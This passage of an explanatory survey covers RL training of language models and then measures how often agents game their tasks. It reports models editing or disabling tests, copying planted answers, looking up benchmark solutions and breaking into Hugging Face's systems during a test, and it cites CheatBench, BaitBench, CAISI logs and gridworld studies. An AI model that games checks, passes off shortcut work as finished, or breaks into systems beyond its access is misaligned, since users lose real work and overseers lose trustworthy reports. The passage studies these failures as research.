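| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If only one of the four answers is right, it is strongly reinforced. When all four are wrong or all four are right, each reward equals the average, so the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. Implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage 0, and the model learns nothing from those answers. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to discard such questions and update the model only on those with mixed results.

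RL depends heavily on the starting model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, every attempt fails in 96% of groups of four attempts and in 85% of groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used. A model that never solves the problem gets no training signal from it, however large the group.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when it took the most common of several answers. It also began to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek did not directly reward it for doing so. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

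These habits may have come from pretraining rather than RL. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model was trained on a large amount of worked reasoning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in stages, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes as alternating between supervised fine-tuning and RL. The last stage added preference rewards, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. On the competitive programming site Codeforces, R1 reached a rating of 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero, and ranked above 96.3% of human participants. The improvement was smaller on realistic software repairs, where the success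 rate rose from 43.2% to 49.2%. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt took a long time to test.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more basic criticism in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. A model may write a long solution with many good and bad steps, and training then adjusts all of them using a single number at the end. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". If the solution reaches the right answer after several wrong steps, training strengthens those steps too. He thought a person would instead go back over the work and decide which parts had helped. But he also said the earlier methods were much worse.

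Information theory supports his point about the quantity of feedback. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries 0.08 bits on average, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens. In supervised learning, by contrast, every token of a worked solution is a separate target.

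One response is to score each step. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better with a reward for each step than with a reward only at the end. But this requires something that can judge the steps, and Karpathy warned that models learn to fool the models that judge them.

### From Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof exactly. Mathematicians can write such proofs in the programming language Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's RL algorithm. Proving a theorem becomes something like a one-player game in which the position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a step in the proof, and the program wins when Lean verifies that nothing remains to be proved.

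According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers automatically translated 80 million statements into formal language to give it problems to practise on, and it learned by searching for proofs of them. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also describes how AlphaProof kept training during the test, on many variations of the hardest problems.

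At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, but according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the programs took several days.

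A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Google DeepMind said it had trained its model with new RL techniques on proofs and multi-step reasoning. OpenAI's researchers credited advances in general-purpose RL and extra computation while the model worked on a problem. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, and Google's solved 10. The best human team solved 11.

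By 2026, models were solving problems that no person had solved. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines. The magazine's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize.

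The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof checkers.

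Progress towards this result had been quick. According to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude had earlier failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made headway on a related question. The hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of numbers, lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. On October 6, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

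None of the 2026 proofs shows how much RL contributed. Each also depended on pretraining and computation, and some depended on a human collaborator. In an account reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge says that he began by combining two ideas in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem, and that Claude got well ahead of him near the end. Lean checked the finished proof, but that doesn't mean it provided the rewards in Claude's training. The evidence for RL is more direct for AlphaProof and the 2025 Olympiad models, because their developers named RL as one of the methods.

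The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". A verifiable reward also requires a definite test, but the proof alone can't establish that the methods will work in other fields.

### One attempt or 256

While these models were setting records, other researchers asked whether RL teaches a language model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

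pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take an invented test with two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 32 | 62% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The RL-trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both are given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models, in mathematics, coding and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved on the first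 attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach some right answers through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. The RL-trained model had also solved 25, with at least one valid chain for 23. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass every test.

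Yue and colleagues found that the base model was already quite likely to write the solutions that the RL-trained model produced. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did increase the number of problems the small model could solve. They contrast the RL results with those in Atari and Go, where agents discovered new strategies by themselves.

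DeepSeek had seen a sign of the same effect before R1. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL made the model's most common answer correct more often but didn't increase the number of problems it solved at least once.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the lost solutions. On some problems the base model rarely gets the right answer. A training run samples only a few answers, so it may strengthen a wrong approach before a right answer appears. This would leave the model in a poor local optimum, like the cheetah on its back, even though it could sometimes solve the problem before training.

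### Gains from random rewards

RL can raise a model's score even when the rewards ignore whether its answers are right, which also suggests that RL often brings out what a model can already do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

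Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, so their effects ought to cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. If clipping limits the relative increase in a token's probability to 20%, a token that starts at 10% gets no further reinforcement once it reaches 12%. A token that starts at 90% can't reach the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 108%. Clipping therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

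The same rewards often did nothing for other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations of the effect and considers the question open. One attributes the gains to clipping, and another to Qwen having seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The third is that strong models improve for other reasons, since clipping seems too weak to account for the gains and some models from other families show them too.

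*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation with newly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards, improved only slightly and erratically with random ones, and rapidly got worse with reversed ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Some of the gain may also come from learning to present answers in the expected form, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the wording of the prompt can greatly change the model's score before training.

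*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an even more extreme test, in which an OLMo 2 model was trained with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that the prompt brings out an existing ability, which even uninformative training can then make easier to use.

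These experiments weaken much of the earlier evidence. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured their large gain on this same Qwen model, so it doesn't prove that the model learned from correct rewards. A study that uses this model and an old test needs to train another copy on random rewards for comparison.

### When RL adds something

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what this means. They followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable. A larger number of others stopped being solved, so the overall score fell despite these gains. But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is beyond the base model, because a model that solves it once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

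In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves no training signal when every answer is wrong. They instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so each failure made that answer less likely. On difficult tests, this training raised pass@256 above the base model's level.

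They then designed a method, BBG, that concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves. These are the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

BBG keeps most of the gain on a single attempt without the usual loss over many. The last row is weak evidence of progress beyond the base model, because the AIME has only 30 questions and the three scores stand for 16, 14 and 19 solved problems. On two larger tests, BBG only matched the base model at 256 attempts. Stopping training early could also avoid much of the usual loss. In ordinary training, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised the average first-attempt score on those two tests from 37.3%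 to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. Pretraining covered only problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL to problems of different lengths and checked each step of the solutions as well as the answer.

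On problems of up to 10 operations, RL improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points on problems longer than any in pretraining. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard didn't work as well. The GRPO table shows why, since both kinds produce groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

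RL could also extend the skill to stories about an unfamiliar subject, but only if pretraining had included a little of that subject. About 1% of the data was enough, while 0.1% was too little. These models had only 100 million parameters and did only arithmetic, so the percentages won't apply directly to large models. But the experiment shows that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond what it learned in pretraining.

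*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RL can enable a model to solve new problems without teaching it any new kind of step. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. The whole proof succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the proof succeeds 7.7% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, although it has only become better at things it could already do. The distinction between sharpening an old skill and gaining a new one becomes less useful as tasks get longer.

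Something similar may apply to research mathematics. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many ideas that people had already toyed with but hadn't put together.

Longer and better-organised training may help too. Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. It periodically reset the reference model used in the drift penalty so that the penalty wouldn't hold back further learning. First-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on the logic puzzles. These gains are compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues, who agree that RL improves the first attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026),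 however, argues that RL can go beyond the base model if training works up to problems on which every attempt would otherwise fail.

The sharpening view still has recent support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors, and concluded that RL changed which answers the models gave but left those representations largely unchanged. The finding concerns one kind of internal signal and is compatible with large gains on long problems.

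Even a model that has only been sharpened can be far more useful than its base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, it needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and something then has to identify that answer. Lean can do this for formal proofs. If the answer can't be checked automatically, the 600 attempts are of little help, and a user is better off with a trained model that is right half the time on its first try.

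## How often do RL-trained language models game their tasks?

An automatic check lets developers train a model on millions of answers that nobody reads, but the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task. In programming, the usual reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. The tests are a proxy for the working code the user wants.

### Passing the tests without fixing the program

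Suppose a model is asked to fix a bug in a program that sorts lists, and three tests each run the program on one list. The model could special-case the tests by adding code that recognises those three lists and returns the expected results, but the program would still fail on other lists. It could alter the scorer, for instance by deleting a failing test. Or it could find and copy a stored answer, such as a corrected version of the program left on the same computer or published online. The copied code would work, but the model wouldn't have shown that it can fix bugs.

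*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems whose tests were easy to game and compared three ways to detect gaming: running extra tests the agent hadn't seen, checking whether it had edited the test files, and asking another language model to judge its work. The judge was highly effective in clear cases. The extra tests added little, and they would miss a copied answer because a correct program passes them however the agent got it.

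Most of the studies below test models after training, when cheating earns no training reward, but many researchers still call the behaviour reward hacking. How often models cheat is a separate question from whether RL causes them to.

### What evaluators found in their own tests

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found them gaming its tests of software development and AI research. According to *Background*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the models changed tests or scoring code, obtained answers used to check their work, and exploited other loopholes, often successfully. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) note in *BAITBENCH* that METR could reduce the behaviour with instructions, but only in narrow settings. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell when it blocked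 access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched for cheating in the logs of tests it had already run. A language model flagged suspicious cases, and people checked every case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give these shares of logs in which cheating produced a passing solution:

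| Test | What the models did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code specially for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

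These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. The averages also don't show differences between models. According to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, five models each tried 498 software repairs once, and OpenAI's o4-mini produced all five cases in the third row. Its rate was therefore 1%, and the other four models' rate was zero. In one case, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, and it switched off the check instead.

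Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined for guessing on Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but none succeeded. In the software repair tasks, some models edited the tests, but this didn't help because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. The low rates in the table therefore partly reflect how well CAISI protected its scoring, and they understate how often models tried to game the tasks.

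### The boat race as a text puzzle

Outside researchers can't retrain commercial models to see how a reward changes their behaviour, so *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small puzzles instead. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017, into text for language models. Some of the puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. The prompt describes the map and the possible moves but not the goal.

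One puzzle, Boat Race, is a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the puzzle, repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. Its hidden reward averaged 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. In another puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead change what it sees so that they all appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 on this puzzle but a hidden reward of only 3.4.

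A high hidden score can also be misleading. One puzzle tests whether an agent will avoid or disable an off-switch to earn more reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the tile that switches the agent off for an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards, without the gap that appeared later. After training on Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. In another puzzle, where a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward and 25 on the hidden one.

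The Boat Race result is less clear a case of reward hacking than it looks, because the reward hardly favoured either behaviour. The Qwen model that drove laps earned an observed reward of 24, about the same as the trained models got by going back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao found that the trained models never tried a full lap, and describe this as a failure of exploration. The result resembles that of the cheetah that settled for travelling on its back, except that the intended behaviour in Boat Race would have earned little extra reward.

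The unstated goal explains part of the gap between models. An explicit instruction to complete laps raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still less than half the score of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which inferred the goal without the instruction.

### Three benchmarks, three kinds of shortcut

Three projects in 2026 set out to measure how often current agents cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes ten categories of task, including mathematics, writing, software repair and board games. In most of them, the instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, but a clue in its files leads to an answer. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to read the answer usually does.

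In one task, a manager assesses the agent's ability by having it design a protein, and a leftover log shows where a colleague's designs are stored. After a checker had rejected seven of its designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the colleague's work, but its next action was to read the colleague's file.

Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported CheatBench's first results in September, with cheating rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. The CheatBench paper includes other models, so its range is different. Grok 4.7 has the highest rate there, at 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest, at 11.2%, with GPT-6 Astra in between at 47.4%.

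Each figure is an average over the ten categories, and a model can do well in one and badly in another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games but in every knowledge-work task. Even Opus 5.5 opened a planted proof in 62% of mathematics tasks. The sycophancy category measures how far a model shifts its probability estimate towards what the user believes or would profit from, rather than counting acts of cheating.

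BaitBench puts the shortcut in the data. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to write programs that predict a number or label, and scored them on a public test set. They later scored the same programs on hidden data where the shortcut no longer worked. In one task, the number to predict has this form:

y = (part that depends on the features) + (offset for this individual) + noise

In the first task, each individual might be a customer and y the amount they spend. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can predict y by averaging a customer's past spending. This does very well on the public test but fails on the hidden data, where all the customers are new. In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test examples. In the third, coin flips determine the labels, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

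Two language models judged each run for reward hacking, and 57.1% of their verdicts were positive. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi K2.5's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

Ambiguity in the instructions can't explain most of the result. The basic instructions didn't say that the program would have to handle new customers, and businesses often predict what returning customers will do, so it may seem harsh to call the customer lookup cheating. But in half of the runs, the instructions warned against this kind of overlap, and 54.0% of the verdicts in those runs were still reward hacking, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

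The third project is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, run by the security startup Gray Swan. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | BaitBench | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
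|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Three data-modelling tasks | Ten categories of work | 25 scenarios |
| What counts | Submitting a solution that relies on a shortcut | Usually, trying to use a forbidden or planted shortcut | Cheating to complete a task |
| Lowest rate | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Highest rate | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

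CheatBench and Gray Swan's tests produced partly similar results for the three models included in both. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the other two, at 11.2% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's tests. Grok 4.7 cheated slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash on CheatBench (77.9% versus 75%) but less on Gray Swan's tests (50.9% versus 62.8%). GPT-6 Astra's 47.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% are harder to compare because both the model and the test changed.

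### Why the rates differ so much

Most CheatBench tasks leave the rule against cheating implicit. Phan and colleagues argue that employers and interviewers don't list every dishonest way to do a job, and that an explicit ban would hint that somebody is checking. They also tested what happens when they add a reminder to the prompt. These are the average scores across the ten categories:

| Reminder | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
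|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 36.7% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| To do its own work | 79.6% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Not to cheat | 58.9% | 17.0% | 13.1% | 2.8% |

A one-sentence instruction reduced Astra's cheating by more than 90% but had little effect on Gemini's. The warning in BaitBench also had mixed results: it lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage points, but four of the seven models showed no significant change and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points. A test with explicit rules will therefore give lower rates for some models, and may also change how the models rank.

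Models sometimes cheat even when the rules are clear. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking tests in which each task had clear rules and an intended route to the answer. The five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Agents also didn't seem to cheat less when they suspected a test. In CheatBench, those that said they might be in a test of honesty cheated 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the others.

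Models also game tasks more often when the tasks are harder to do honestly. The gaming rate in BaitBench fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think this is because more data makes an honest prediction easier. The rate didn't fall in the task with repeated customers, where looking up old results remained the easiest way to get a high score.

In some CheatBench tasks, honest work can't succeed. The checker for the protein task accepts only the planted designs, and the one for the writing task rejects anything that doesn't nearly match another candidate's text. A valid drawing always ranks sixth, and the checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejects the correct number of pieces. Phan and colleagues made success appear possible because an agent that sees a task is broken may reasonably try to repair it. The cheating rates for these tasks therefore measure how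 often agents cheat when honest attempts keep failing. Grok 4.7 cheated in every writing, drawing and protein task but in only 15% of the software repairs. These tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A small chess experiment isolates the effect more clearly. Agents had access to a chess engine and were originally prompted to show that they could beat the best chess programs, which they can't do by their own play. When Phan and colleagues instead prompted them to show their ability against "other players", Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% to 15% of games, and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each model played only 20 games per prompt, but Astra's drop is far too large to be chance. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes similar behaviour in a programming task that was impossible to complete, where agents often gamed the tests even when the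 prompt forbade it.

An agent also has to find a shortcut before it can use it. On matched CheatBench tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models, and used fewer of those they found. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of tasks with its developer's own software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its tools and instructions.

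Finally, researchers disagree about what to count. If an agent reads a planted answer and then solves the problem honestly, CheatBench usually counts this as cheating because the agent opened the answer. BaitBench's judges were told to count reading the test labels only if the submitted solution relied on them. CAISI's table counts only cheating that produced a passing result, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

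*Every Model Cheats* (2026) shows how much this can matter on a single benchmark. An earlier study of Cybench found that 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%) relied on published solutions or altered tests, more than ten times CAISI's 0.3%. The two studies tested different sets of models, and the 3.4% covers only successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it counts a web search as cheating if the agent searched for the name of the puzzle or competition.

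The two judges in BaitBench gave the same verdict in 93.6% of cases, and a third model from a different developer put the overall rate of reward hacking at 59.5%. The two judges disagreed most on the task with random labels, where one found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. Disagreement between judges can therefore matter for borderline cases, but it can't explain the gap between 1% and 50%.

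### What a rate of 1% means in daily use

TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's argument that the target rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent has n independent chances in a day and cheats with probability p on each, the probability that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the pass@k formula. The table applies this formula to a 1% rate and three of Gray Swan's rates, using invented values of n.

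| Rate per chance | Cheats at least once in 10 chances | Cheats at least once in 100 chances | Average number in 100 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 1 |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | 4.1 |
| 62.8% | over 99.9% | almost certain | 62.8 |

An agent that has 100 opportunities to cheat each day and takes 1% of them cheats once a day on average. A company running 1,000 such agents would have about 1,000 cases a day to find, most of which might look like finished work. For the same agent to have a 95% chance of going a day without cheating, its rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 1,950 opportunities.

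Researchers would need to see an agent complete about 5,800 independent trials without cheating to be 95% confident that its true cheating rate was below one in 1,950. CheatBench's writing category has 20 tasks, and a model that never cheats in 20 trials could still have a true rate of up to 14% at the same confidence level.

The independence assumption is unrealistic, because the same weakness tends to recur in the same kind of work. A user who gave Claude Fable 5.1 only board games would have seen much less cheating than one who gave it only client reports. Real work also contains fewer planted answers, and many of its opportunities to cheat may be less tempting than those in a benchmark. But some opportunities arise without anyone planting them. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika gives the example of an agent that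 might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering for a freelance design job.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a LessWrong post, explains that the test measured whether models could find and exploit real security flaws. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both of which OpenAI had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The models first compromised research infrastructure, then Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, they were looking for a solution to the benchmark.

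This can reasonably be called specification gaming, because the test was meant to measure whether the models could exploit particular flaws, and a stolen answer would have earned the score without showing that they could. The models in CAISI's logs that looked up puzzle answers did the same thing by much milder means. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI itself identified reward gaming as a contributing factor. The LessWrong post calls the incident one of the most egregious examples of reward hacking outside the laboratory.

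Specification gaming doesn't require a reward, so the term can apply to this test of finished or nearly finished models. One could object to calling the behavior reward hacking, a narrower term that strictly does require a reward.

A more serious objection is that the term draws attention to a flaw in the test. Even if OpenAI had put the answers out of reach, it would still be unacceptable for a model to break into another company. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, describes the unreleased model as "clearly misaligned", meaning that it pursues aims its developers don't want. Phan and colleagues likewise say that such incidents result in failures of security and human control as well as inflated scores.

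Both descriptions can be right. Specification gaming explains why the models sought the answers, while the harm came from the methods they used to get them. The incident is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it is a single case and OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test.

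## What makes gaming grow, and what reduces it?

To learn how training produces cheating, researchers train agents on rewards they have deliberately made slightly wrong, and separately measure how well the agents meet the true objective. Cheating rates alone don't show this because they describe only finished models.

### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They made some agents more capable than others, mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, training lowered the true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size,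 because larger agents behaved in a completely different way.

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake.

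An invented example shows why the proxy favours this. Suppose 20 cars on a 3 km stretch drive at 28 metres per second if another car merges at 24, and at 30 if it stays stopped on the ramp. The average speed is 27.8 metres per second if the car merges and 28.6 if it stops, even counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car waits ten minutes, the average journey time rises from 108 to 124 seconds. The average journey time keeps rising as the car waits, but the average speed falls no further once the car has stopped.

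Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Longer training in the Atari game at first raised both the proxy reward and the true reward, but then the true reward fell. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, but that wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

However, a wrong proxy doesn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly any proxy could be hackable, and these experiments show that whether an agent hacks it can depend on the agent's abilities. A developer who tests a reward on a small model may therefore see no sign that a larger model could hack it.

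### How far to optimise a learned reward

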